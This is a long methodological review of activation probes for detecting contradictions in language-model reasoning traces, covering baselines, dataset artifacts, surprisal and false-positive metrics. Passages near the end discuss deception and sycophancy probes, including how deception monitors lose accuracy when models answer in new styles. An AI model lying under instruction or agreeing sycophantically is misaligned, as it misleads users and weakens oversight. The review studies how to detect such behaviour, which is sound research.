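These results don't show that the activations lack the information. Because of an alignment problem, Subhnil and colleagues read each step's activations too early. In about half of the traces, the position they read for the final step is in an earlier step. The labels are also noisy, because a handful of restarts gives only a rough estimate of whether the model can still recover.

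The fatal step may be a valid choice rather than a contradiction or an error. For example, a model might choose a correct method that takes too long to finish, since each restarted run could write only 4,096 more tokens. A trace that contradicts itself can also still reach the right answer, because the model can correct itself later. A detector that found every contradiction might therefore do badly on this test.

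### Why one probe scored 0.95 and the other 0.81

The two headline scores come from very different tests:

| | Yuan and colleagues | Subhnil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B and 8B, in reasoning mode |
| Problems | 200, from easy to hard | 35,854, all hard |
| Share of traces that were correct | 53% in training | 80% and 83% |
| Longest trace | 512 or 1,024 tokens | about 16,000 tokens |
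| Text baseline | words of the first step, 0.59 | features of the whole trace, 0.77–0.78 |

The choice of problems probably matters most. A probe can do well on a mix of easy and hard problems by recognising the hard ones, but Subhnil and colleagues left out the easy ones. The type of model matters too. Yuan and colleagues' distilled DeepSeek R1 model, which is more like the Qwen3 models, scored 0.85 on new problems, so much of the gap disappears when the models are more alike.

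How each group split its data is a less likely cause. Both tested their probes on problems not in the training set. Subhnil and colleagues also tried a looser split, in which nearly all test traces shared a problem with a training trace. This raised the AUROC by less than 0.01.

The two groups drew such different conclusions because they used different baselines. Subhnil and colleagues compared the probe with a set of decision trees, which was a stronger baseline than logistic regression on the same 11 text features. Logistic regression scored 0.75 for the 4B model and 0.74 for the 8B model. Against those scores, the probe would have passed the 0.05 margin for both models, so the choice of text classifier alone would have changed their conclusion.

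### Answers that form before the text states them

A probe may also succeed early because the model has already settled on an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models for this. At each step, they converted the activations into probabilities for the next word, then compared the correct answer's probability with whether the trace had already stated the answer. The two agreed on only 62% of steps on average. Most mismatches came after the answer had stabilised in the activations, while the trace continued.

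Li, Yang and colleagues call 15.5% of the mismatches "contradictory states", meaning that the activations and the text clearly disagree about whether the model has reached the answer, not that two claims contradict each other. For example, the activations may favour 12 before the trace reaches it. When the answer is a short string such as "2", the method may count its appearance in an earlier calculation as a stated answer. The method also tracks only the correct answer, so it can't show which wrong answer a model has settled on.

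### A direction for self-correction in DeepSeek R1

An informal experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek R1, tested something closer to contradiction. The researcher had the model write solutions to maths problems, cut each one off at a natural break about halfway through, and made a second copy with the last number changed. For example, if a solution says that four boxes hold six pens each and that there are 24 pens, changing 24 to 29 makes the total contradict the line before it. An edit might not create a contradiction if the number is unrelated to anything earlier.

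The researcher then measured how much more likely the model was to continue with words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait", "But" or "Actually", after the altered copy than after the unaltered one. The researcher kept only the pairs that showed a clear difference, roughly 21,000 of about 49,000. The direction was the difference between the mean layer-20 activations of the altered and unaltered copies. Transferring only the component along this direction from one copy to the other reproduced most of the difference in how strongly the model favoured the correction words.

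The researcher also held the component at a fixed value while the model wrote. At the high value typical of altered traces, the model started to correct itself when there was no mistake. At the low value typical of unaltered traces, it continued without correcting real mistakes, including the non-mathematical claim that the capital of France is Tokyo.

The direction partly lines up with the vectors the model uses to produce "Wait" and "But", so adding it directly raises the probability of those words. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the effect passed through later layers. Also, when the researcher suppressed the direction, the model dropped the correction instead of opening it with a different word.

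Even so, the direction may represent an upcoming interruption rather than the mistake itself. The researcher kept only the pairs in which the model was already more likely to react, so the direction comes from mistakes that tend to trigger a correction. Two observations suggest that it represents more than an upcoming interruption. The signal rose at the altered number, before a correction would normally begin, and in the unaltered traces the researcher checked, it was strongest at a clear error that the model never corrected. But the researcher did not measure how often the direction misses errors or responds when there are none. An altered number is also unexpected, so the direction could be tracking surprise.

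These results are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues, who found that removing their error direction made little difference to whether the model reached the right answer. Clamping the DeepSeek direction changed whether the model stopped to correct itself, and a model can do that and still get the answer wrong.

### Separating contradiction from error

None of these experiments labelled pairs of steps that contradict each other. Altering numbers in a trace would be one way to create such pairs. Suppose that the model states the farmer's daily milk total once, correctly, as 260 litres and repeats the figure a few lines later. A researcher could change either mention to 270, or both:

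| First mention | Later mention: 260 | Later mention: 270 |
|---|---|---|
| 260 | correct and consistent | contradictory |
| 270 | contradictory | wrong but consistent |

An error detector should flag every version except the one with two correct totals, while a contradiction detector should flag only the two versions in which the totals differ.

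## What else might a contradiction probe be detecting?

Contradictory texts often differ from consistent ones in other ways. They may contain more negation words or false claims, and a probe can score well by detecting these differences instead of the contradictions. Researchers ran into this problem earlier in natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

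### Guessing the label from one sentence

To build the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), crowd workers read an image caption, called the premise, and wrote three sentences about it, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true, and one definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) reports that a simple text classifier trained on the hypotheses alone chose the right label for 67% of them, even though picking out the contradiction should require seeing the caption. On MultiNLI, a corpus with more varied text, the classifier scored about 53%. Always choosing the most common label would have scored about 35% on either corpus.

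The classifier worked because the workers took shortcuts. One contradicted a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks by writing that she was not taking money for them. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of a contradiction. "Sleeping", which conflicts with almost any activity, was another, and so was "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. None of the five words that most strongly indicated a contradiction appeared in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues.

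Direct denial is only one way to contradict a sentence. In *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025), a language model classified only 29% of 275,000 contradictory pairs from NLI data as strict negations.

### What later datasets did

Deleting the easy examples can create new clues. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the labels instead.

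Several later datasets take a similar approach. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) describes benchmarks that add a negation to the premise, the hypothesis or both, with people labelling each new pair. The program used to build *LawngNLI* (2022) creates contradictions by both adding and removing negations. It skips sentences whose negated form would be rare enough to reveal the label.

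*ScoNe* (She, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) also varied what the negation applies to. In "The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse", the "not" doesn't apply to the fall. Each of the 1,202 sets has six examples with up to two negations. The labels are "entailment" and "neutral", so the test doesn't cover contradiction, but it shows how an overall score can mislead. A rule that ignores every negation gets four of the six examples right and fails the two in which exactly one negation matters. With the best prompt, OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 82% overall but 43% on one of those two types.

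Having language models write the examples seems to make the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions that SNLI's workers received. Classifiers that saw only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the models' examples, compared with 72% for the same kind of classifier on SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its hypotheses with the word "swimming" were contradictions. The endings in ContraTales could have similar clues because o4-mini wrote them. A classifier trained on the endings alone would reveal such clues.

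A low score on this kind of test can be misleading too. *SEA-NLI* (2026) reports F1 scores of 21% to 29% from hypotheses alone, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the dataset is robust against simple clues. But the test appears to have used general-purpose models, not classifiers trained on the hypotheses. A model that hasn't seen the labels can't learn which words go with them, and it may sensibly answer "neutral" to almost everything.

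### Pairs that separate the properties

Each row of this table has a contradictory text that lacks a certain property and a consistent text that has it. A probe that detects only that property would get both wrong.

| Property | Contradictory text | Consistent text |
|---|---|---|
| Negation words | The tank is full, and it is empty. | The tank is not full, and it is not empty. |
| False last claim | Paris is in Italy. Paris is in France. | Paris is in Italy. Italy contains Paris. |
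| Surprising wording | The kettle is not on the stove. The kettle is on the stove. | The kettle is on the stove, next to a flamingo. |
| Greater length | It is noon and midnight. | The parcel came early, so Ruth signed for it and left it by the door. |
| Topic: famous puzzles | The bus is full, and it has ten empty seats. | The barber paradox is about a man who shaves other villagers. |
| Format: numbered premises | The lamp is on. The lamp is off. | Premise 1: The lamp is on. Premise 2: The lamp is bright. |

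Lee's controls for length and vocabulary cover only some of these properties, and hedging words may be another.

Activation size needs a different approach, because researchers can't determine it from the text. The size of a vector h is ‖h‖ = √(h₁² + h₂² + …). If a probe's score is d · h, doubling every number in h doubles the score without changing the vector's direction. A probe could therefore pick out contradictory texts just because their vectors are larger. "The lamp is on. The lamp is off." and "The lamp is on. The radio is off." are a reasonable starting pair because they end in the same word, but researchers would have to measure the vectors to check whether their sizes match. Dividing each vector by its size before scoring removes any difference in size.

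### When each label has its own source

When each label comes from a different dataset, a probe can predict the labels perfectly from format alone. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 250 questions from each of three benchmarks to Qwen3-14B. They labelled the questions by the kind of reasoning each benchmark is meant to test: deductive (LogiQA), inductive (ARC-Challenge) or abductive (αNLI), which means finding the best explanation. A linear probe at layer 32 predicted these labels with 100% accuracy.

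They then tested whether format could explain this result:

1. They trained a probe to identify the benchmark instead. It also scored 100%, as it had to, because the two sets of labels divide the questions identically.
2. They tried to predict the kind of reasoning from the number of answer options alone, which is two in αNLI and four in the others.
3. They dropped αNLI, so that every question had four options. The probe still separated the other two benchmarks almost perfectly.
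4. They fitted a regression that predicts each activation vector from the benchmark, the number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the prediction from the real vector and trained a new probe on what was left. Its accuracy was about 33.5%, and chance is 33.3%.

Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation came entirely from format. But the last step would also remove a real difference in reasoning. Suppose one number in the activation vector rises by 2 when a text is contradictory and by 3 when it comes from dataset B. If all the contradictory texts come from B and all the consistent ones from A, the number is 5 for contradictory texts and 0 for consistent ones. A regression on the dataset predicts both values exactly, so subtracting its predictions leaves 0 for every text and removes the contradiction signal along with the dataset signal.

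If half the texts in each dataset are contradictory, the regression predicts the averages, 1 for A and 4 for B. Subtracting these averages leaves +1 for every contradictory text and −1 for every consistent one. The removal works in this case because knowing the dataset doesn't reveal the label.

The experiment therefore shows that the probe's 100% accuracy is no evidence of distinct kinds of reasoning, but it doesn't rule out such differences. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that removing the benchmark may also remove genuine signal, and they leave for later a test that removes only option count and response length. Their 33.3% result for option count alone also looks wrong, because answering "abductive" for two options and "deductive" for four would be right for 500 of the 750 questions, or 67%.

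The same problem affects any contradiction probe whose positive and negative examples come from different sources, including Tang and colleagues' probe for kinds of knowledge conflict. Using both positive and negative examples from each source avoids the problem, and no later correction can fully replace this step.

### Trigger words and counterexamples

Even when the sources match, a feature may respond to a few characteristic words. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for reasoning. For each combination of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 SAE features whose activation differed most between reasoning traces and ordinary web text. They then found the words that activated each feature most and inserted a few of those words into 64-token passages of web text.

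In the main experiments, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. In some models, the share of features counted depends heavily on the threshold. In Gemma 2 2B, 43% to 56% of the features rose by at least 0.2 standard deviations, but only 1% to 2% rose by at least 0.8, which Ma and colleagues count as a large effect.

They tested 248 of the remaining features with counterexamples written by Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model. Gemini guessed what pattern a feature detects, then wrote two kinds of text:

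- Text without reasoning that has the pattern. It counts against the feature if it activates it to more than half of its maximum on the reasoning samples.
- Paraphrases of reasoning that avoid the pattern. They count against the feature if its activation falls below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini classified none of the 248 features as representing reasoning. One feature activated on phrases like "first need to" in a passage about hikers crossing a mountain pass, but not on reworded explanations of how AI systems caption images.

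Some of the counterexamples are questionable. In one text "without reasoning", the narrator works out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for pre-drilled holes, which is simple reasoning. One paraphrase states that AI's ethical risks are greatest during data collection but shows no reasoning steps. The test also covers only single features, so a probe that combines many features could still detect something that none of them detects alone.

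Ma and colleagues suggest that SAEs may favour such cues because their training limits how many features can be active at once. One feature can capture a word like "wait", which recurs in many traces, but the reasoning varies between traces and would need many features.

Researchers could test a contradiction probe in the same way. They would insert "not", "but" and "cannot" into consistent texts without making them contradictory, and rewrite contradictions without those words. If the probe detects contradiction, neither change should affect its scores much.

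### Surprisal as a rival detector

A sentence that contradicts the one before it is often unexpected. Surprisal measures how improbable the model found a word w, given the text before it:

surprisal(w) = −log P(w | preceding text)

In *Word Surprisal Correlates with Sentential Contradiction in LLMs*, Shi, Hauer and colleagues (2026) tested how well surprisal alone detects contradictions. They wrote each pair of sentences as "Since [premise], therefore [hypothesis]" and averaged the surprisal of the hypothesis's content words, leaving out words like "the" and "of". One example is the true claim that the capital of Malta is Valletta. With no premise, "Valletta" has a surprisal of 0.16. After the false premise that the capital is Brasília, it rises to 2.5, and in the "since … therefore" frame it reaches 12.8.

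They ran the test on four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters.

| Test set | AUROC |
|---|---|
| SNLI image captions | 0.67–0.70 |
| bAbI, simple statements about where people are | 0.56–0.87 |
| Wikidata facts about capitals, languages and software | 0.98–1.00 |

The near-perfect scores on Wikidata are weak evidence that the probe detects contradictions. A consistent pair in that set states the same true fact twice in identical words, while a contradictory pair follows the true fact with a false one. A probe could therefore predict the label by detecting repetition or by detecting whether the last claim is true. Shi and colleagues swapped the two sentences in the pairs about capitals, so that the last claim was always true. Accuracy fell, but it fell least in the "since … therefore" frame.

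Surprisal can also miss obvious contradictions. When "John is not in the kitchen" was followed by the claim that he is in the kitchen, the second "kitchen" had low surprisal under Llama 3.2 3B, probably because the word had just appeared.

A contradiction probe may learn to detect surprise instead, because the activations determine the model's word probabilities and so contain information about what the model expects next. An AUROC of 0.70 on SNLI would then be no evidence that the probe detects anything more than surprise. Any activation probe should therefore have to beat surprisal on the same texts. Surprisal is also simpler to use, since it needs no trained probe and only a few labelled examples to set a threshold. A stricter test would combine surprisal with length and negation counts, then check whether adding the probe's score improves the result.

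However, surprisal can partly reflect the contradiction itself, as in the Malta example, where the premise raises it from 0.16 to 12.8. Subtracting a sentence's surprisal without the premise from its surprisal with the premise would help separate contradictions from sentences that are odd in any context.

### Crossing contradiction with negation and falsehood

Eight short texts about the Eiffel Tower can distinguish a probe that detects contradiction from one that detects negation or falsehood. Each of the last five columns shows which texts a probe would flag if it detected only that column's property.

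| First sentence: the tower is … | Last sentence: it is … | Contradiction | "Not" | Last sentence false | Any sentence false | New city named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in Paris | in Paris | no | no | no | no | no |
| in Paris | in Rome | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| in Paris | not in Rome | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| in Paris | not in Paris | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| in Rome | in Rome | no | no | yes | yes | no |
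| in Rome | in Paris | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| in Rome | not in Paris | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| in Rome | not in Rome | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

A probe that detects only one of these features, the word "not", a false last sentence or a new city, would flag two of the four contradictions and two of the four consistent texts, for a balanced accuracy of 0.50. The column for new cities matters because a probe could predict the label from repeated words in the earlier design with Jack's hair.

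Falsehood anywhere in the text is harder to rule out, because every contradiction contains a false claim. A probe that detects falsehood would flag all four contradictions and two consistent texts, for a balanced accuracy of 0.75. Those two texts place the tower in Rome in the first sentence and agree with that in the last, so each contains two false claims, while each contradiction contains one. They should score at least as high as the contradictions if the probe responds to falsehood, and as low as the true consistent texts if it responds to contradiction.

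In texts without "not", a contradiction always names a new city, so surprisal should distinguish contradictory texts from consistent ones. In texts with "not", a contradiction repeats the city from the first sentence, so surprisal could do worse than chance.

Researchers can use these texts to diagnose an existing probe, or train a new one on similar texts about some landmarks and test it on others. The test should include other ways of saying "not", as in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), which uses four linguistic forms of negation and checks that each example is grammatical and unambiguous and negates the intended part of the sentence. A sentence such as "The tower, which is not a church, is in Paris" would show whether the probe responds to a "not" that is irrelevant to the location.

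The same eight texts could also describe an invented tower in one of two invented cities. A model can't have learned where that tower is, so a probe that relies on learned facts should drop to chance accuracy, while a probe that detects contradiction should do about as well as before.

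## How should false positives be measured?

Most steps in a reasoning trace are probably consistent, so even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. This is easy to miss on a test set like ContraTales, where half of the texts are contradictory.

### When contradictions are rare

Suppose that 1% of 10,000 reasoning steps are contradictory, and that a detector flags 90% of the contradictory steps and 5% of the consistent ones. It flags 90 of the 100 contradictory steps and 495 of the 9,900 consistent ones, so 90 of its 585 flags, or 15%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of contradictory and consistent steps, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

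The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of steps that are contradictory, r is the true positive rate and f is the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The table applies this to 10,000 steps, with r at 90% throughout.

| Contradictory steps | False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
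| 1% | 0.1% | 90 | about 10 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 9 | about 10 | 47% |

False alarms accumulate over the steps of a trace, as they do over its tokens. If errors are independent, a detector with a 5% false positive rate per step has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of flagging a consistent 50-step trace at least once. At 0.1% per step, the chance is about 5%.

False positives probably aren't independent across steps, since a detector might flag steps throughout a trace with unusual notation and none in another trace. In the extreme case, a detector with a 5% false positive rate per step would flag every step in 5% of the consistent traces and none in the rest. The rate per step doesn't determine the rate per trace, so researchers need to measure both.

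### Why F1 and AUROC can mislead

F1 ignores the consistent texts that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. When half of the texts are contradictory,

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

A detector that flags every ending has r = f = 1 and scores 0.67 on ContraTales. If only one ending in ten were contradictory, it would score 0.18, and the lexical-overlap baseline's 0.66 would be a respectable result.

The probe's F1 of 0.75 on ContraTales is compatible with very different detectors:

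| Contradictions found | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.75 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.75 |
| 100% | 67% | 0.75 |

Ivanova and colleagues avoid F1 for this reason in their tests on reasoning traces. They multiply the true positive rate by the true negative rate, the share of negative cases left unflagged, and call the product g-mean². A coin toss scores 0.25 and flagging everything scores 0. In one task where half of the cases were positive, GPT-5.2 flagged every case when given a few labelled examples. Its F1 would be 0.67, but its g-mean² is 0.

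G-mean² treats missed contradictions and false positives as equally important. A detector that finds 90% of contradictions with a 5% false positive rate has the same g-mean² as one that finds 95% with a 10% false positive rate. If 1% of steps are contradictory, the first detector's precision is 15% and the second's is 9%.

AUROC combines performance at every threshold, including thresholds that would produce far too many alarms to be useful. If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the detector with 15% precision has an AUROC of 0.98. The same assumption gives the share of contradictions that a detector would find at a fixed false positive rate:

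| AUROC | Found at a 5% rate | Found at a 1% rate | Found at a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 27% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Real scores may not be normal, so researchers should measure these shares directly. They can set the threshold so that the detector flags, say, 0.1% of consistent validation texts, then freeze it and measure both rates on the test set. Setting the threshold this way requires no contradictory texts, but the texts labeled consistent must contain no contradictions. Suppose 1% of them contain contradictions nobody noticed, and the detector correctly gives these texts the highest scores. A threshold that flags only the top 0.1% would then miss nine in ten of these contradictions.

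### How many consistent texts a test needs

In Lee's study, Gemma's own verdicts had a false positive rate of 59%, because it rejected 10 of 17 coherent controls. With so few controls, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 36% to 78%. The rate also depends on which verdicts count as false positives. Gemma called eight of the ten rejected controls paradoxes, so it called at most two of them contradictions. If only "contradiction" counts, the rate is at most 12%, with an upper confidence limit of 34%.

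Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, the control "The previous sentence is false" is labeled coherent, but Gemma processed each statement separately, so this one had no previous sentence to refer to, and rejecting it would be reasonable.

Even no false alarms on 17 controls would have left a lot of doubt, because a detector with a false positive rate of 16% has about a 5% chance of raising none. As a rule of thumb, if a detector raises no alarms on n consistent texts, its false positive rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 texts without an alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. A single alarm among the 300 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

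These limits assume the texts are independent. If the 300 texts are ten rewordings of each of 30 stories, and the detector treats all versions of a story alike, the test has only 30 independent cases and the upper limit is about 10%. Lee gives a similar warning about the study's confidence intervals, because several of the study's prompts are rewordings of the same puzzle.

*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) measures false positives directly, but for a detector that reads only text. The researchers inserted pairs of contradictory statements into long stories and asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, to find the errors. They also made 24 control stories in which the two inserted statements were consistent. The model reported a contradiction of the type being tested in 25% of the controls, with a 95% interval of about 12% to 45%.

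It reported some kind of fault in 79% of the controls. The paper counts all of these as false positives, but most of them described a shift in style that the inserted text had caused. Without the controls, the researchers could have mistaken a reaction to the edit for detection of the contradiction. Researchers who create contradictions by editing traces also need controls with equally noticeable edits that leave the trace consistent.

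### Consistent texts that look contradictory

Reasoning traces often place opposing statements side by side without asserting both. A test needs many such passages, called hard negatives, and contradictory versions that differ from them as little as possible.

| Type | Consistent text | Contradictory version |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | The total is 40. No, that's wrong: the total is 44. | The total is 40. The total is 44. |
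| Proof by contradiction | Suppose n is the largest whole number. Then n + 1 is larger, so there is no largest whole number. | The largest whole number is n. The whole number n + 1 is larger. |
| Quoted disagreement | Ana says the shop is open. Ben says it is closed. | The shop is open. It is closed. |
| Case analysis | Case 1: x is positive. Case 2: x is negative. | x is positive. x is negative. |
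| Changed conditions | The lamp was on at noon. It was off at one. | The lamp was on at noon. It was off at noon. |
| Negated restatement | The door is open. It is not shut. | The door is open. It is not open. |
| Hedged alternatives | Ruth may be 30. She may be 31. | Ruth is 30. She is 31. |

In these pairs, words such as "suppose", "says" and "may" appear only in the consistent versions, so a detector could learn to treat them as signs of consistency. Some contradictory texts should therefore include such wording too. For example, a text could give two different totals and use "No, that's wrong" only to withdraw an unrelated claim about the tip, leaving the contradiction in place.

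The false positive rate for each type of step matters as much as the average. If a detector flags none of 950 ordinary steps but all 50 revisions, its overall rate is 5%, yet it raises a false alarm on every trace that contains a revision. A detector that reacts to rechecking would have a similar problem. In an example from Ivanova and colleagues, Qwen3-32B checks its answer to a maths problem 13 times without changing it. A detector with an independent 10% chance of flagging each check would have a 75% chance of flagging at least one.

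The four stories printed from ContraTales are at best a partial test for false positives. In one, bald Jack visits the barber for scalp oil in the consistent ending and for a haircut in the contradictory ending, so the two closely resemble each other. But none of the four contains a revision, a quoted disagreement or a proof by contradiction.

A set of hard negatives doesn't show how often false alarms would occur in ordinary use, because it deliberately contains more difficult cases than usual. Researchers also need unedited traces to estimate that rate. Annotators can estimate the detector's precision by reading every passage it flags, but estimating how many contradictions it missed takes much more work. In the example with 10,000 steps, only 10 of the 9,415 unflagged steps are contradictory, so annotators would have to read about 940 of them to find one.

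### What happens on new data

A threshold that works on one kind of text may fail on another even if the detector still ranks the texts correctly. Suppose consistent texts score about 1, contradictory texts score about 3, and the threshold is 2. If a new topic adds 2 to every score, the AUROC on that topic is still 1, but the detector flags every text.

Ivanova and colleagues found signs of this problem in detectors for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user only because the user stated an opinion. Their linear probe had a g-mean² of 0.81 on moral dilemmas, but when they applied their probes with the same thresholds to judgments about sarcasm, g-mean² fell to around chance. AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold, fell less, so they attribute much of the drop to the thresholds. In such cases, researchers could reset the threshold using consistent texts of the new kind.

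A new threshold can't help if a probe fails to rank deceptive examples above honest ones. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models to tell whether a system prompt had instructed the model to answer honestly or falsely. On familiar data, the AUROC was at least 0.998 for all four model sizes. When the models answered in eight styles, such as those of a pirate or a robot, the average AUROC fell to between 0.485 and 0.759, and was lowest for the largest model. On a different deception dataset, one of the largest model's probes scored 0.147, so it usually ranked honest examples above deceptive ones.

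Kumar then trained probes on four of the styles as well as the original data, and they scored 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model on the other four styles. Comparison probes trained without any of the styles scored 0.916 and 0.921 on the same test, so the varied training added only about 0.06. This weakens Kumar's conclusion that the earlier failure was entirely due to narrow training data. For the 27B model, Kumar had also switched from layer 27 to layer 34, and attributes the difference between the ordinary probe's two sets of results to this change. If so, the layer mattered much more than the extra styles.

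Labels based on instructions can also hide false positives. In 29% to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave a correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The probes separated these examples from the honest ones as well as they separated the successful lies, so they seem to respond to the instruction rather than to the model's answer. The test counted these flags as successes, but they would be false positives for anyone trying to detect false answers. The same could happen if researchers told a model to contradict itself and labelled its outputs as contradictions without checking them.

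### Comparing probes with readers of the text

A fair comparison between a probe and a text baseline uses the same false positive rate for both and gives the baseline all the text the model received. Kumar's text baseline scored only 0.48 to 0.56, but it probably didn't receive the system prompts, because their wording alone would have revealed which answers came from a model told to lie. The activations could still carry information about those prompts.

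Ivanova and colleagues compared probes with GPT-5.2, which read the reasoning traces. In one task, the detector had to predict whether Qwen3-32B would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The test contained equal numbers of positive and negative examples in each length range, so a detector couldn't succeed just by measuring length. Probes trained on other kinds of problems had AUROCs above 0.90. GPT-5.2 did worse than chance when its threshold was set on such problems, and in at least 93% of cases it predicted that the model would stop.

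The results were more mixed for detecting whether a model had followed a hint attributed to a Stanford professor. On familiar kinds of questions, GPT-5.2 scored a g-mean² of 0.77, and the linear probe scored 0.66. On unfamiliar kinds, an attention probe scored 0.67, compared with 0.46 for GPT-5.2 without examples and 0.40 for TF-IDF.

GPT-5.2 had at most a handful of labelled examples, while the probes were trained on far more. The comparison therefore measures the benefit of training as well as that of using activations. A fairer comparison would be between the probes and a language model trained on the text with the same labels.

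*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) made this comparison for correctness, not contradiction. The study used Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. The detectors used the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning, before it had stated an answer, to predict whether it would answer a logic question correctly.

| Detector | AUROC |
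|---|---|
| DeBERTa, trained to read the text | 0.770 |
| Activation probe | 0.758 |
| TF-IDF | 0.641 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained to read the text | 0.552 |
| Probabilities the model gave its own tokens | 0.515 |

The probe scored 0.21 higher than the Qwen reader but about the same as the DeBERTa reader. The comparison is imprecise because only 45 of the 412 test answers were wrong, and it also depends on the labels. When Kirin judged each response by the first final answer it gave instead of the last, DeBERTa's score fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. On a second set of questions, which Kirin labelled by the first final answer from the start, DeBERTa again did about as well as the probe.

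Kirin also used the second set, which had 1,164 questions, to test whether the detectors were just recognising difficult questions. A baseline that combined the token probabilities with six facts about each question, such as the number of proof steps, scored 0.681, compared with 0.683 for the probe. Adding the activations to this baseline raised its score by 0.053, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Kirin repeated the analysis with 31 random ways of breaking ties when dividing the questions into groups, and the interval excluded zero in 16 of them. Whether the activations appeared to help could therefore depend on how ties were randomly broken.

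Kirin also compared right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 such pairs, and TF-IDF, which uses only word counts from the text, did so in 75%. The probe therefore detects something besides the question's difficulty, but word counts do about as well.

The method of combining text and activations can also distort the result. Earlier versions of Kirin's study compressed 24,576 activation values together with a few text features, which gave the text features almost no weight. The combined detector behaved like the probe alone, so it couldn't show what the activations added. Kirin corrected this by compressing only the activations and then adding the other features.

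Probes may be most useful when a model shows no sign of doubt. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) selected questions about company filings on which a model gave the same answer eight times. On one benchmark, 15% to 23% of these answers were wrong. Probes detected the errors with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best baselines. Those baselines used signals such as token probabilities and the model's own judgment of its answer, so they don't show how well a trained reader of the text would do.

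Suppose that 200 of 1,000 such answers are wrong and that the scores are normally distributed, as in the earlier table. At a 5% false positive rate, a probe with an AUROC of 0.77 would flag about 55 of the wrong answers, while a baseline with an AUROC of 0.63 would flag about 24. Each would also flag 40 correct answers. More than half of the answers the probe flags would be wrong, despite its modest AUROC, because wrong answers are common in this setting.

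## Do hedging words indicate a contradiction?

A program can count words such as "perhaps", "might" and "wait" in a reasoning trace without reading any activations. If models tended to hedge near contradictions, the count would detect them with very little compute. So far there is little reason to trust this method, because a hedge can accompany a contradiction but can also remove one, and models often state false claims without hedging.

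### What a hedge does to a contradiction

Adding "possibly" to both sides of a contradiction removes it. A person who hasn't looked inside a tank can truthfully say that it is possibly full and possibly not full, because what they know is consistent with both.

A claim and its negation can still contradict each other when both are hedged with a word like "probably". If "probably" means a probability above 0.5, a tank can't be both probably full and probably not full, because the two probabilities must sum to 1. More generally, if one hedged statement means that a claim's probability is above a, and another means that the probability of its negation is above b, both can be true only if a + b is less than 1.

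| First claim | Second claim | Can both be true, given the same information? |
|---|---|---|
| full | not full | No |
| possibly full | possibly not full | Yes |
| probably full | possibly not full | Yes |
| probably full | probably not full | No |
| certainly full | possibly not full | No |
| full | possibly not full | Disputed |

A word list that treats all hedges alike can't tell the compatible pairs from the incompatible ones.

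### "It is raining, and it might not be raining"

This sentence sounds wrong, but philosophers disagree about why. One view is that "might" describes the speaker's knowledge. It could be raining without the speaker knowing, so both halves could be true together. On this view, the sentence sounds odd only because people who assert that it is raining imply that they know it is.

On that view, the sentence resembles Moore's paradox, which G. E. Moore discussed in 1942. A typical example is "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves can be true, since it can rain without the speaker believing it, but nobody can sensibly assert them together.

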